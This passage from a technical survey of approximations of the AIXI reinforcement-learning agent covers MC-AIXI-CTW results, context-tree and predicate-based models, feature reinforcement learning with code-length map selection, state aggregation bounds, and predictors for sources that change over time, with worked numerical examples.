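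| Pacman | 2 + 16 + 8 | 96 | 3.7 | optimum unknown | – |

The encoding affects how much the agent can remember. In Tiger, rewards take up most of the context because they use seven of the eleven bits in each step. A context that covers 2.6 steps is enough for tic-tac-toe only because each observation contains the whole board.

Kuhn poker needed five million steps even though a round is short and the deck has three cards. Luck probably makes it difficult, since the differences between good and bad strategies are small compared with the chips that change hands at random.

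The single-tree version of 2010 needed a million steps for rock-paper-scissors, compared with 10,000 for the factored version, and 50,000 for the cheese maze, compared with 2,500. Some of the difference may have other causes, because the 2010 figures are for optimal play and the factored version's are for near-optimal play.

Veness and colleagues also compared the agent with two earlier algorithms. U-Tree builds a small set of states from its history by splitting them where the rewards differ, and Active-LZ predicts with a method derived from the Lempel–Ziv compression algorithm. MC-AIXI-CTW matched or beat both in all eight smaller domains for which there were results. However, the researchers had to write their own version of U-Tree, and testing for splits made it too slow for long runs. They could not run Active-LZ on tic-tac-toe because it would have had to go through all 19,683 possible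 observations at every step.

Another experiment measured how much the tree search contributed. A simpler planner used the same amount of experience and the same number of simulations, but built no tree. It tried each possible next action, followed it with random ones and averaged the rewards. It did about as well as tree search in most domains. In Extended Tiger, however, it averaged −0.97 per step, close to the −1 for always listening, while tree search averaged 3.97. Standing up is worthwhile only if the agent then opens the right door, which gives a reward of 30. Random actions open the tiger's door just as often, for a penalty of 100, so standing up gets a low average reward in the simulations even when the agent knows where the tiger is.

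These results measure how well the agent performed with the model it had learnt, not the reward it collected while learning. At various points the researchers stopped the learning phase, turned exploration off and averaged the reward over the next 5,000 steps. In rock-paper-scissors, the exploration schedule made about 95 per cent of the first 10,000 actions random, and random play breaks even. By then the model was nearly good enough for optimal play, but the agent had earned almost nothing. A robot acts in the real world while it learns, so its designer would want to know the reward both during and after learning.

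### Pacman

For Pacman, Veness and colleagues also reported the reward during learning. The game has about $10^{60}$ underlying states. The agent's 16 observation bits encode adjacent walls, ghosts and food in a straight line of sight, the smell of nearby food, and whether a power pill is active. The agent gains 10 for each food pellet and 100 for clearing the maze, and loses 1 for each move, 10 for hitting a wall and 50 for being caught.

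The agent's play kept improving with more experience and with more simulations per decision. It learned to avoid walls, look for food and run from ghosts. It did not learn to chase ghosts after eating a power pill, although the published reward scheme includes no bonus for catching one. It sometimes behaved erratically in long corridors with no food or ghosts in sight, perhaps partly because its context covers only 3.7 steps and it soon loses track of where it came from.

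The agent is still a standard baseline. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) compares it with AIQI-CTW, which predicts its future reward directly instead of searching.

### What a window of recent bits leaves out

Veness and colleagues describe two main limits of their agent. Full Bayesian planning is intractable unless the lookahead is very short, so the agent needs added random exploration. The agent also does poorly if no tree of bounded depth predicts the environment well, or if only a very large tree does, because learning such a large tree would take a prohibitive amount of experience. They considered it unrealistic to expect the agent to handle real images or audio.

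An image of 64 × 64 black-or-white pixels takes 4,096 bits, so the same pixel in the previous image is 4,096 bits back. A 96-bit context covers a row and a half. Text has the same problem on a smaller scale. *Hacking Generative Perplexity* (2026) applies context tree weighting to text with a depth of 20 bits, which is at most two and a half bytes.

A deeper tree would reach further back but would not solve the problem, because a context tree has to split on the bits in order, most recent first. Suppose the next bit depends only on the bit eleven places back, and the ten bits in between are random. The tree has to split on those ten before it can use the relevant bit, which makes 2,048 contexts. With 100,000 bits of data, each context has about 49 cases, and the bound on the total loss from learning the probabilities is 7,800 bits. A tree that could skip the ten random bits would need only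 two contexts, and the bound would be 18 bits.

*Skip Context Tree Switching* (Bellemare, Veness and Talvitie, 2014) allows such skips by adding a wildcard to contexts, so that B?Y matches BAY, BOY and BUY. In one of its examples, an alphabetical list of six-letter words, the best clue to a word's first letter is the first letter of the previous word, which the model can reach by skipping the five letters in between. Each context may skip up to $K$ separate stretches of the past. The number of operations per symbol rises from the order of $D$ to the order of $D^{2K+1}$, where $D$ is the depth. For a depth of 96 and a single skip, that is up to 885,000 operations instead of 96, ignoring constant factors. An older method, which averages over all orders in which a tree might examine the bits, takes on the order of $2^D$ operations.

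*Context Tree Switching* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2011) introduced context tree switching, the variant that skipping builds on. In the original algorithm, each tree in the average either splits a node for the entire sequence or never does. The variant also averages over ways of switching between the two as data arrive. Forecasts can then rely on short contexts while data are scarce and on long ones later. For the three-context tree and 10,000 symbols, the guaranteed maximum loss rises from 26 to 65 bits, but the variant compressed the files of the Calgary Corpus, a standard test collection, consistently better than the original, with computation of the same order.

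Bellemare and colleagues tested skipping on the same collection and on predicting the screens of Atari 2600 games, where they found it especially useful. Context trees can predict some images, but game screens are much more regular than camera frames, and the tests measured only prediction, not how well an agent played.

Under both methods, the KT estimators never discard a count, so after the world changes, their forecasts move as slowly as the one-bias learner's did after the coin swap. The half-and-half rule can also handle changing sources by splitting a sequence by time.

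### Contexts built from questions

Veness and colleagues proposed building contexts from predicates, which are yes-or-no questions about the history, instead of raw bits. The answer to "Did the robot hit a wall in the last thousand steps?" summarises a thousand steps in one bit. Each node of the tree then holds a question, and the answer determines the branch. The recursion stays the same, so the algorithm still averages over all trees using computation proportional to the number of questions. However, the designer has to choose the questions and put them in a fixed order.

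*A Direct Approximation of AIXI Using Logical State Abstractions* (Yang-Zhao, Wang and Ng, 2022) applies the idea to a simulated epidemic. The disease spreads through a network of 1,133 people and 5,451 links, taken from records of email contacts. At each step, a person may test positive, test negative or go untested, which takes two bits to record. One observation therefore takes 2,266 bits, and a 96-bit context would cover 48 people at a single step.

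Their agent, Φ-AIXI-CTW, could vaccinate or quarantine the best-connected people, or do nothing. Positive tests and interventions both reduced its reward, and ending the epidemic brought a large bonus. The researchers generated 1,489 predicates about things like the infection rate among groups of people and how often the agent had recently taken each action.

A tree over 1,489 questions would be too large, so the agent first selects some of them. For each possible reward, the selection method looks for combinations of answers that make that reward unusually likely compared with its overall frequency. This keeps rare but important rewards from being ignored. The method then drops any question whose answer makes no difference to that comparison. Because the result depends on the order of the questions, the method repeats this on 500 random groups of eight and keeps the questions that remain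 most often. The context trees then predict the next answers and reward from the current answers and action.

The agent learned plausible strategies. With a weak vaccine, it quarantined people almost all the time and ended the epidemic quickly. With a strong one, it mostly vaccinated and quarantined only at particular moments. U-Tree and another method that builds states by splitting received the same predicates, but neither improved with experience. The choice of predicates also mattered, and Φ-AIXI-CTW failed to improve when a standard random forest selected them.

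The selection was far from perfect and kept a seemingly random assortment of predicates about past actions. Each predicate came up fewer than three times on average across the 500 groups of eight, which left a lot to chance. The agent also never learned that vaccinating somebody more than twice has no further effect. Yang-Zhao and colleagues explain that the predicates did not contain enough information to isolate this, and expect that better background knowledge would help. A predicate context can reach arbitrarily far into the past, but it retains only the information that its designers chose predicates to capture.

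Later work lets the set of questions grow. *The Problem of Social Cost in Multi-Agent General Reinforcement Learning* (2024) criticises earlier approximations of AIXI for fixing a finite class of models in advance, which leaves an error that no amount of data can remove. While it runs, the agent in *Dynamic Knowledge Injection for AIXI Agents* (2023) accepts new models, each with its own way of summarising the history into states, and weights them by how well they predict rewards. A person or a separate program that constructs features still has to supply the models.

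A designer who cannot decide between recent bits and predicates can use both. As Veness and colleagues note, a weighted average of two mixtures is also a mixture. If a tree of recent bits and a tree of predicates each get half the weight, the combined log-loss is at most one bit more than that of the better tree, however long the agent runs. The combination takes as much computation as running both trees.

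## Choose a map from sensory history to states

Complete histories never recur, because every step adds an action and a percept. To learn from frequencies, an agent therefore has to treat some different histories as the same situation. Context trees do this by grouping histories that end in the same bits or have the same answers to a list of questions. More generally, a designer can use any map $\Phi$ that sends each history $h$ to one of a manageable number of states, $s=\Phi(h)$. If the states form a Markov decision process, standard methods can find a good policy from counts of what followed each state and action.

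Sometimes the right map is obvious. In chess against an opponent who never changes strategy, the current board is enough. For a thrown ball, the last two positions are enough because together they give the velocity, and for a coin of unknown bias, the number of heads and tails so far is enough. For a robot with a camera, the right map depends on the task, because small differences between images rarely matter for driving a car but matter a great deal for telling a painting from a copy.

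*Feature Markov Decision Processes* (Hutter, 2008) proposed that the agent itself should choose the map, using only its own past data. *Feature Reinforcement Learning* (Hutter, 2009) developed the idea more fully and gave the approach its name.

### Scoring a map by code length

Each candidate map turns the history into a sequence of states $s_{1:n}$, alongside the actions $a_{1:n}$ and rewards $r_{1:n}$. Its cost is

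$$\mathrm{Cost}(\Phi\mid h_n)=\mathrm{CL}(s_{1:n}\mid a_{1:n})+\mathrm{CL}(r_{1:n}\mid s_{1:n},a_{1:n})+\mathrm{CL}(\Phi),$$

where CL stands for code length in bits. For $n$ independent symbols from an alphabet of $m$, with observed frequencies of entropy $H$, the code length is $nH+\frac{m-1}{2}\log_2 n$. The second term pays for stating the frequencies. The agent applies this formula separately to the states that followed each combination of state and action, and then to the rewards. The last term in the cost penalises complicated maps.

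With a single state, the state sequence takes no bits to encode, but the rewards look random and take many bits. With very many states, the rewards may be easy to predict, but the long list of transition probabilities takes many bits. The best map lies between these extremes. Observations affect the total number of bits only through the map, so the agent never has to predict a whole camera image. MC-AIXI-CTW, by contrast, predicts every bit of every percept.

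Hutter illustrates the cost with an agent that has only one action. At each step it observes a fair coin flip, 0 or 1, and its reward is twice the previous flip plus the latest one. The reward code uses only the current state. The table applies Hutter's formulas, which leave out small constants, to 1,000 steps.

| Observations kept | Number of states | Bits for the states | Bits for the rewards | Total |
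| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none | 1 | 0 | 2,015 | 2,015 |
| the last one | 2 | 1,009 | 1,027 | 2,036 |
| the last two | 4 | 1,048 | 48 | 1,096 |
| the last three | 8 | 1,195 | 84 | 1,279 |

Without memory, the four rewards look equally likely, so each takes two bits to encode. Remembering the latest flip reduces the reward to one bit, but encoding the flip takes another bit, so the total is still two bits per step. Remembering two flips reduces the total to one bit per step, because each state has two equally likely successors and determines the reward. Remembering a third flip saves nothing more and adds 183 bits for the extra probabilities to learn.

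The cost gives a bit of state and a bit of reward equal weight, so minimising it can select a bad map. Suppose a lamp turns red or green at random at each step, and the agent can press a left or a right button. On one random step in ten, the agent gains 1 if it pressed left for red or right for green, and loses 1 otherwise. A map that ignores the lamp has a cost of about 0.57 bits per step, all of it for coding rewards. Including the lamp reduces the reward code to 0.47 bits but adds a full bit of state, totalling 1.47. The map that ignores the lamp therefore has the lower cost, although an agent using it earns nothing on average.

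Hutter expected the cost to penalise large sets of states too heavily, and proposed a version that sums over all possible state sequences and so codes only the rewards. Yang-Zhao and colleagues simply drop the state code, which would make the lamp worth including. But the remaining code predicts rewards only one step ahead, so a map can score well without distinguishing situations that differ only in later rewards.

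### From the map to an action

Hutter's algorithm searches for a map that gives a short code length. It starts from any map and repeatedly splits a state in two or merges two states. It always keeps a change that shortens the code, and it keeps a change that lengthens the code by $d$ bits with probability $2^{-d}$, so that the search can escape from a poor map.

Given a map, the agent estimates the probability $\hat T(s'\mid s,a)$ of each transition and the average reward $\hat R(s,a,s')$ from its counts. It then solves

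$$Q(s,a)=\sum_{s'}\hat T(s'\mid s,a)\Big[\hat R(s,a,s')+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\Big]$$

for the value $Q$ of every action in every state, and takes the action with the highest value. The discount $\gamma$ is a number below 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay.

To make the agent explore, Hutter adds an imaginary state with a very high reward and pretends that each action has led there once from every state. An action the agent has tried twice then seems to lead there one time in three, while one it has tried 999 times seems to lead there only one time in 1,000. The agent keeps testing changes to the map while it waits for the next percept, then adds the percept to its history and repeats the calculation.

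### Four small tests

Nguyen, Sunehag and Hutter ran the first experiments in *Feature Reinforcement Learning in Practice* (2011). Their maps were context trees over past actions and observations, restricted to trees in which the current state, next action and next observation always determine the next state. They ran ten searches in parallel, each with a different tolerance for changes that raise the cost, and sometimes swapped maps between searches.

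Their agent first took 5,000 random actions and used the resulting history to choose a map. It then switched to Q-learning, which adjusts the value of the latest action after each step and needs no model of the world. The test domains were those used to test MC-AIXI-CTW, and the comparison also included U-Tree and Active-LZ.

| Domain | States in the chosen map | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 × 4 grid | 34 | Optimal after the 5,000 random steps, like MC-AIXI-CTW and U-Tree |
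| Tiger | 39 | Positive average reward after 5,000 steps, level with MC-AIXI-CTW from 10,000 |
| Cheese maze | 43 | Slightly behind MC-AIXI-CTW at 5,000 steps, level from 10,000 |
| Kuhn poker | 89 | Comparable to MC-AIXI-CTW, while U-Tree and Active-LZ lost money |

The grid has 16 cells and the cheese maze has 11. The maps have more states than cells because each state stands for a recent sequence of actions and observations, and several sequences can end in the same cell. In the cheese maze, the chosen tree used older history only after ambiguous observations, such as a corridor view that occurs in several places.

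The new agent finished in minutes, while MC-AIXI-CTW took hours. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that MC-AIXI-CTW is the more principled method. All four domains need only a short memory, and a long phase of random actions does no harm in them, though it would be risky for a robot near a staircase.

The paper reports that the new agent, MC-AIXI-CTW and U-Tree all found the optimal policy in Tiger. As the paper describes it, the agent listens twice and opens the indicated door if the two reports agree; otherwise it listens once more and follows the majority. This policy is not optimal. Two conflicting reports cancel out, so after a third the agent is only 85 per cent sure, and opening a door then loses 6.5 on average. Listening until one door has two more reports in its favour than the other would earn about 1.08 per step, compared with 0.33 for the policy described.

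They also changed the cost, weighting state bits by 0.1 and reward bits by 0.9. In the lamp example, this is not quite enough to favor including the lamp, because the weighted cost is 0.52 bits per step with it and 0.51 without it.

### States that preserve only values

All of this is meant to make the states behave like a Markov decision process, in which every history in a state leads to the same next states and rewards with the same probabilities. Hutter (2014), in *Extreme State Aggregation Beyond MDPs*, proved that the agent doesn't need this and can group histories with quite different dynamics, as long as each action has nearly the same optimal value in all of them. An action's optimal value is the expected discounted reward from taking it and then acting as well as possible.

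In an example from Hutter, the discount is 0.5, and the future is worth 4/3 from any history in a good group and 2/3 from any history in a bad group. One history in the bad group earns nothing now but always leads to the good group, so it is worth 0.5 × 4/3 = 2/3. Another earns 1/6 now and leads to either group with equal probability, so it is worth 1/6 + 0.5 × 1 = 2/3. If one state contains both histories, its estimated probabilities depend on how often each occurs. But any mix of the two is worth 2/3, so the error in the dynamics does not change the value.

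Merging histories into one state can lead an agent to choose the wrong action even when the histories share the same best action. In a counterexample with two situations and an agent that cares only about the next reward, action A gives a reward of 1/6 in the first situation and 1 in the second, while action B gives 0 and 1/2. A is better in both. But A always leads to the first situation, while B leads to either with equal probability. An agent that treats the two situations as one state finds that A gives 1/6 on average in the long run and B gives 1/4, so it chooses B.

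If the optimal values within each state differ by at most $\varepsilon$, the resulting policy loses at most $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$ in discounted reward. Hutter turns this into a bound on the number of states. Round the optimal value of every action to a grid, and put histories with the same rounded values in the same state. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a permitted loss of $\varepsilon'$, the number of states is at most

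$$\left(\frac{3}{\varepsilon'(1-\gamma)^3}\right)^{|\mathcal A|},$$

where $|\mathcal A|$ is the number of actions.

| Discount | Permitted loss | 2 actions | 4 actions | 10 actions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 1 out of a possible 10 | 9 million | 8 × 10¹³ | 6 × 10³⁴ |
| 0.9 | 0.1 out of a possible 10 | 900 million | 8 × 10¹⁷ | 6 × 10⁴⁴ |
| 0.99 | 1 out of a possible 100 | 9 × 10¹² | 8 × 10²⁵ | 6 × 10⁶⁴ |

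The bound holds for every environment, however large its observations are and however much of the past its rules depend on. It is still enormous, mainly because the number of actions is in the exponent. Hutter would prefer to group histories only by their best action and its value, which would make the number of states grow only in proportion to the number of actions. He left open whether this always keeps the loss small.

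The construction is also circular, because an agent that knew the optimal values would not need the states. It shows only that a small enough map exists. An agent that has found such a map can learn from ordinary counts, provided it keeps trying every action in every state and the averages converge. But the agent can't detect a bad map from its own calculations, because the equation for $Q$ has a solution even when the map puts all histories in one state. Hutter suggests comparing a map with a finer one and keeping the coarser map if the values and best actions are the same.

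In 2014 no known algorithm could learn such maps with a performance guarantee. Guarantees did exist for algorithms that choose among candidate maps, if at least one of the maps gives a true Markov decision process. The total reward these algorithms lose by step $n$ grows roughly between $n^{1/2}$ and $n^{2/3}$. Over a million steps, the loss is on the order of 1,000 to 10,000, ignoring constants that can be large.

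*Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* (Majeed, 2021), a thesis that Hutter supervised, extends the theory with convergence guarantees for Q-learning on states that preserve only action values. It also analyses maps that jointly group states and actions. In a maze with mirror symmetry, for example, moving left in one half can count as the same choice as moving right in the other.

Majeed also replaces each action with a sequence of yes-or-no decisions, which removes the number of actions from the exponent. Four such decisions can encode ten actions. With the discount spread over the four decisions, Hutter's bound for the longer sequence is about 3 × 10¹⁰ states, down from 6 × 10³⁴ in the first row of the table.

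### Logical maps and new knowledge

Yang-Zhao and colleagues also tested their agent, whose predicates are written in a formal logic, on four problems smaller than the simulated epidemic, including one where a taxi has to collect and deliver a passenger. The agent matched or beat U-Tree and PARSS-DT, the other state-splitting method from the epidemic tests. Because its states recur, it can also save the results of its tree search and reuse them throughout its life, which MC-AIXI-CTW cannot do because it plans from complete histories.

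The theory of value-preserving states helps explain why the agent kept vaccinating people who had already received two doses. Most of the selected predicates described the current infection rate, so two histories with the same rate but different numbers of past vaccinations fell into the same state, even though another dose was worth much more in one than in the other.

That agent could not revise its predicates once it had chosen them. The agent in *Dynamic Knowledge Injection for AIXI Agents* accepts new models as it runs. It gives each new model the weight it would have if its past log-loss had equalled that of the whole mixture. Suppose the mixture has a log-loss of 5,000 bits so far and the worst model has 5,300. A new model that took over the worst model's weight would need to gain 300 bits before it counted as much as one that started level with the mixture.

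In the experiments, the agent replaced its lowest-weighted model every 4,000 steps. At first only 5 per cent of a new model's predicates were informative, and the share rose by five percentage points with each replacement. The agent clearly beat U-Tree and PARSS-DT on the taxi and epidemic problems. It also improved faster than a variant in which each new model inherited the weight of the model it replaced. In rock-paper-scissors, where two predicates are enough, U-Tree was more stable than the agent, probably because each new model disturbed the weights of the others.

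The paper compares the agent's estimates of future reward with those of the best sequence of available models. Over the whole run, the total expected squared difference is at most

$$4kH^3r_{\max}^2\ln|M|,$$

where $k$ is the number of switches in the sequence, $H$ the lookahead, $r_{\max}$ the largest reward and $|M|$ the number of models so far. With five switches, a lookahead of ten, rewards of at most 1 and 20 models, the bound is about 60,000. Over 80,000 steps that allows a typical error of 0.9 in a total of about 10. The sequence may switch only to a model that has just arrived, so the guarantee does not cover a return to an older model when earlier conditions come back. The paper also acknowledges that supplying useful predicates is a huge burden on the human expert.

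### How the choice of map fails

The number of possible maps grows too quickly with the length of history they use for a search to examine more than a tiny fraction of them. The formula of Nguyen and colleagues gives the cheese maze, which has four actions and six observations, 65 context trees that use at most one step of history and about 3 × 10⁴³ that use at most two. Their restriction on the trees removes many of these, but the number still grows too fast for an exhaustive search.

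A search that makes one small change at a time can also get stuck. In the example with coin flips, remembering one flip lengthens the code by 21 bits, although remembering two would shorten it by more than 900. Hutter's rule accepts a 21-bit increase about once in two million attempts, and the increase grows as more data arrive. Running several searches in parallel, each with a different tolerance for increases, makes it easier to get past this step. Yang-Zhao and colleagues suspect a similar problem in U-Tree and PARSS-DT, which test predicates one at a time even when many are useful only in combination.

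Another danger is that the world changes after the agent has found a good map. Suppose the reward is randomly 0 or 1 for 10,000 steps, and after that it is 1 exactly when a lamp is green. A learner that starts after the change would notice the pattern within about ten steps. An agent that scores maps by the length of the reward code over its whole history needs about 280 steps after the change before including the lamp gives a shorter code. Even then, it predicts a reward of 1 with only 51 per cent probability when the lamp is green, because its counts still include the old cases. After 1,000 steps the probability is 55 per cent. If the agent has stored only its states and discarded the raw observations, it cannot test a map that includes the lamp on its past data.

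Rare rewards make it hard to choose a map, because until the first reward arrives, every map predicts the rewards equally well and the map with a single state scores best. If a reward requires one particular sequence of ten actions, with four to choose from each time, 5,000 random actions have about a 0.5 per cent chance of producing it. A single state also hinders exploration, because the agent counts how often it has tried each action in each state. After 4,000 steps it has tried each action about 1,000 times in that one state, so nothing looks unexplored, even if it has never left the first room. Majeed lists sparse rewards among the problems for future research.

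## Allow for sources that change over time

Many sources are stable for a while and then change abruptly, as when a robot rolls from carpet onto tile. Researchers call such a source piecewise stationary because its statistics stay the same within each segment between changes. A KT estimator adapts slowly to a new segment because it gives old data as much weight as new data. A predictor can adapt faster by discounting old data, averaging over the times at which it might have restarted, switching between ready-made models, or storing a model of each regime and recalling it when the regime returns.

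### Discounting

The simplest remedy is to multiply both of the KT estimator's counts by a factor slightly below one before adding each new symbol. With a factor of 0.98, a toss from 34 steps ago counts half as much as the latest one, and the two counts never total more than 50. After the coin is swapped and the probability of heads rises from 0.1 to 0.9, the forecast for heads passes 0.5 in about 34 tosses, compared with 500 without the discount.

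However, the estimator never has more than 50 tosses' worth of evidence, so its forecasts keep fluctuating even if the coin never changes. It then loses about 0.007 bits per toss, or 7,300 bits over a million tosses, while the ordinary KT estimator loses at most 11 bits in total. A factor of 0.998 cuts the loss per toss to a tenth, but the forecast can then take about 350 tosses to pass 0.5. Choosing a constant factor means guessing how fast the world changes and assuming that this pace stays the same. *Generalized Probability Smoothing* (2017) analyses a family of discounted estimators whose rate can differ at every step.

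### Partition tree weighting

Partition tree weighting, which Veness and colleagues introduced in 2012, averages over many ways of dividing time into segments. It works with any base model $\rho$, such as a KT estimator, and starts a fresh copy of it in each segment. For a sequence of up to $2^d$ symbols, with $k=2^{d-1}$ marking the midpoint,

$$\mathrm{PTW}_d(x_{1:n})=\tfrac12\,\rho(x_{1:n})+\tfrac12\,\mathrm{PTW}_{d-1}(x_{1:k})\,\mathrm{PTW}_{d-1}(x_{k+1:n}).$$

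The first term models the whole stretch with one copy of the base model. The second splits the stretch at its midpoint and applies the same rule to each half, down to single symbols.

If the only split allowed in the sequence 00001111 is in the middle, it separates the four zeros from the four ones. The probability is 0.00107 without the split and 0.0748 with it, the same as for 01010101 in the context tree, because this method divides the data by time as a context tree divides it by the preceding symbols. Splitting 01010101 by time lowers its probability from 0.00107 to 0.00055, since each half still contains two zeros and two ones.

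The table shows how the average reacts once the ones begin.

| Symbols seen | Weight of the split | Average's forecast for a 1 | Forecast of one KT estimator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0000 | 50% | 0.300 | 0.100 |
| 00001 | 83.3% | 0.667 | 0.250 |
| 000011 | 93.8% | 0.804 | 0.357 |
| 0000111 | 97.2% | 0.863 | 0.438 |

Allowing every further halving as well raises the log-loss on all eight symbols from 4.72 to 5.82 bits, because the extra halvings allow for changes that did not happen.

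Partitions get the same weights $2^{-\Gamma}$ as context trees, with $\Gamma$ now counting nodes in the tree of halvings, so the average favours long segments. Repeated halving can partition 32 steps in 458,330 ways, but only one segment at each level is in progress at any moment, so the algorithm tracks just 21 segments for a million steps. An older method by Willems averages over every possible partition and tracks a possible restart at every past step, so its total computation for a sequence of $n$ steps grows as $n^2$. Partition tree weighting needs on the order of $n\log n$ operations and $\log n$ memory.

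This saving has a cost, because real changes seldom fall on a midpoint. To mark a change at an arbitrary time, the tree has to cut the surrounding stretch into smaller and smaller pieces. Veness and colleagues prove that a partition with $|\mathcal P|$ segments never needs more than $|\mathcal P|\,\ell$ pieces, where $\ell=\lceil\log_2 n\rceil+1$. With KT estimators as the base model, the log-loss therefore exceeds that of somebody who knows every change time and every bias by at most

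$$|\mathcal P|\,\ell\left(\tfrac12\log_2\left\lceil\frac{n}{|\mathcal P|\,\ell}\right\rceil+3\right)$$

bits. For the coin that changes once in 1,000 tosses, this is 127 bits, but it is a worst case over all change times. If the swap comes after toss 500, nine pieces are enough and the loss is at most 49 bits. If it comes after toss 512, a midpoint, two pieces are enough and the loss is at most 14 bits. The slower mixture over all 999 swap times lost at most 21 bits wherever the swap fell.

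In *Variable Splitting Binary Tree Models Based on Bayesian Context Tree Models*, Nakahara, Saito and colleagues (2026) remove the restriction to midpoints by fitting the position of each split to the data, which gives smaller trees. Their algorithm needs the complete record before it starts, so it could find the regimes in a robot's logs at the end of the day but not supply forecasts during the day. They tested it only on synthetic data.

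In their experiments, Veness and colleagues placed changes and biases at random and compared partition tree weighting with discounted KT estimators and two earlier ways of averaging over restarts. Partition tree weighting lost the fewest bits when there were few changes. With many changes, one of the earlier methods was slightly better but took five times as long. They also compressed the Calgary Corpus using context tree switching, with partition tree weighting in place of its KT estimators. This reduced the compressed size of a file of geophysical data from 4.38 to 4.20 bits per byte, and that of one of the program files from 2.39 to 2.25. Discounting the KT estimators instead achieved about half of these gains. Neither method made much difference on ordinary text.

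### Switching between known experts

Sometimes the designer already has a model for each regime and only needs to know which one applies. A plain Bayesian mixture is slow here too. After 500 tosses of the 0.1 coin, the weight of the 0.9 coin is so small that it takes about 500 tosses of the 0.9 coin to recover.

*Tracking the Best Expert* (Herbster and Warmuth, 1998) solves this with an algorithm called fixed share. It keeps one weight per expert and updates the weights by Bayes' rule, but after every step it moves a fraction $\alpha$ of each expert's weight to the others. With three coins and $\alpha=0.001$, no coin's weight starts a step below about 0.0005. The 0.9 coin then needs 11 bits of evidence to match the leading coin's weight, and each toss after the swap supplies 2.5 bits on average, so it takes the lead after four or five tosses.

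Fixed share is itself a Bayesian mixture, over sequences of experts in which a switch occurs with probability $\alpha$ at each step. By dominance, its log-loss on $n$ symbols with $N$ experts exceeds that of any sequence with $k$ switches by at most

$$\log_2 N+k\log_2\frac{N-1}{\alpha}+(n-1-k)\log_2\frac{1}{1-\alpha}$$

bits. The last term pays for all the steps at which a switch could have happened and did not. It grows in proportion to $n$, which makes the choice of $\alpha$ important. The table gives the bound for the three coins with a single swap halfway through.

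| Switching rate | Bound for 1,000 tosses, in bits | Bound for a million tosses, in bits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 24 | 14,509 |
| 0.001 | 14 | 1,456 |
| 0.00001 | 19 | 34 |
| $1/t$ at toss $t$ | 22 | 41 |

Koolen and de Rooij list two drawbacks of fixed share. The rate must be fixed in advance, and the bound depends on the length of the data even if the number of switches does not grow. They describe variants whose rate falls over time or adapts to the data, and one for switches that come in clusters. A rate of $1/t$, as in the last row, needs no tuning, but later switches add more to the bound, so it suits a world in which changes become rarer.

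Fixed share is less straightforward when the experts are still learning, a case Koolen and van Erven examine. A KT estimator that has counted every toss from both coins predicts neither coin well. Partition tree weighting avoids this problem by restarting the estimator in each segment. Veness and colleagues also argue that it is better at keeping the supposed changes from clustering too tightly, though it needs more time and memory by a logarithmic factor.

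None of these methods can learn a timetable. If the coins alternate every 500 tosses, fixed share incurs extra loss at every swap, which a predictor with the rule built in would avoid. *Universal Individual-Sequence Prediction with a Primitive-Recursive Superpredictor* (2026) proves that a single predictor can be asymptotically optimal for sequences that switch among stationary sources on an unknown timetable. The timetable must be primitive recursive, which roughly means that a program can compute it using only loops whose length is known before they start. The theorem concerns the long-run average, so it does not limit how many swaps may pass before the predictor does well.

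### The forget-me-not process

Partition tree weighting learns every segment from scratch, even if the same regime has occurred many times before. *The Forget-me-not Process* (Milan, Veness and colleagues, 2016) adds a memory. The method still averages over partitions, but at the start of a segment it gives half the weight to a fresh base model and shares the other half equally among stored copies of earlier models. When a segment ends, the algorithm finds the model that predicted it best, trains a copy on the segment and adds the copy to the store.

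Recalling one of 15 stored models takes 1 + log₂ 15, or 4.9, bits. Learning a coin's bias from scratch over 500 tosses takes at most 5.5 bits, so memory can save very few bits on coins. It should save many more when the base model is slow to learn, and the experiments confirm this.

In the first experiment, a hidden opponent repeatedly drew one of seven biased coins and tossed it about 200 times on average, for 5,000 tosses in all. In the second, the base model was a neural network, and the data were images of handwritten digits, with the same digit repeated for about 300 images at a time. The table gives the log-loss beyond that of the true source for the coins and the log-loss per image for the digits, both converted to bits.

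| Predictor | Coins, total extra loss | Digits, loss per image |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Base model alone | 1,131 | 135.7 |
| With partition tree weighting | 227 | 135.7 |
| With the forget-me-not process | 214 | 124.2 |
| Separate networks trained in advance, with the digit known | – | 119.5 |

Restarting accounts for almost all of the improvement on the coins, but it does not help on the digits, because a fresh network cannot learn a digit from a few hundred images. Memory closes about 70 per cent of the gap to the networks trained in advance.

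In a third test, the algorithm received frames from 45 Atari games in random order. Milan and colleagues report that it quickly learned a model of each game and did an excellent job of choosing the right one, but their evidence is a video, and they give no error rate.

If the store can grow without limit, the computation grows slightly faster than the square of the sequence's length. The practical version therefore limits the store to a fixed number of models, merges duplicates and deletes the oldest model when the store is full. As a result, the agent first forgets the regimes that have been absent longest. A robot that sees snow once a year, for example, could lose its model of snow before the next winter.

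Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, used a simplified version to identify which game an agent was playing. The paper is mainly about elastic weight consolidation, a training method that protects a network's old skills by keeping the parameters most important to them close to their old values. In the Atari experiments, one network had to learn ten games that came and went without labels, so the method could protect the right skills only if the agent recognised each game.

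The recogniser kept a simple statistical model of the screen for each game and used fixed share with a rate of $1/t$ to decide which one applied. It updated all the models over a short window, then kept the update only for the model that fitted best. It always kept one untrained model in reserve, and if that model fitted best, the agent concluded it had met a new game. When the researchers supplied the true labels instead, the total score rose only modestly.

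Atari games are easy to tell apart, however, because they look so different. The recogniser modelled only the current screen, so it could not have separated two regimes that look the same but respond differently to actions. For example, a floor may look the same to a robot whether it is wet or dry. To notice the difference, the robot would need models that predict how its wheels respond to its commands.

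### What returning regimes are worth

Milan and colleagues prove that their process's loss exceeds the bound for partition tree weighting by at most about one bit per segment. Their bound does not improve when an earlier regime returns, so the argument for using memory relied on experiments.

Gafni, Iyengar and Zeevi (2026), in *Data Reuse in Non-Stationary Learning*, prove that memory helps in a simpler problem, forecasting the mean of noisy readings. The mean changes $S$ times in $T$ steps but takes only $M$ different values. A forecaster who knows the change times and starts again after each one has a total error on the order of $\sigma\sqrt{ST}$, where $\sigma$ measures the noise. If the forecaster also recognises when the mean returns to an earlier value, and pools all the earlier readings for that value, the error falls to the order of $\sigma\sqrt{MT}$. With 1,000 changes among four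 values in a million steps, the errors are about 31,600$\sigma$ and 2,000$\sigma$, ignoring constants.

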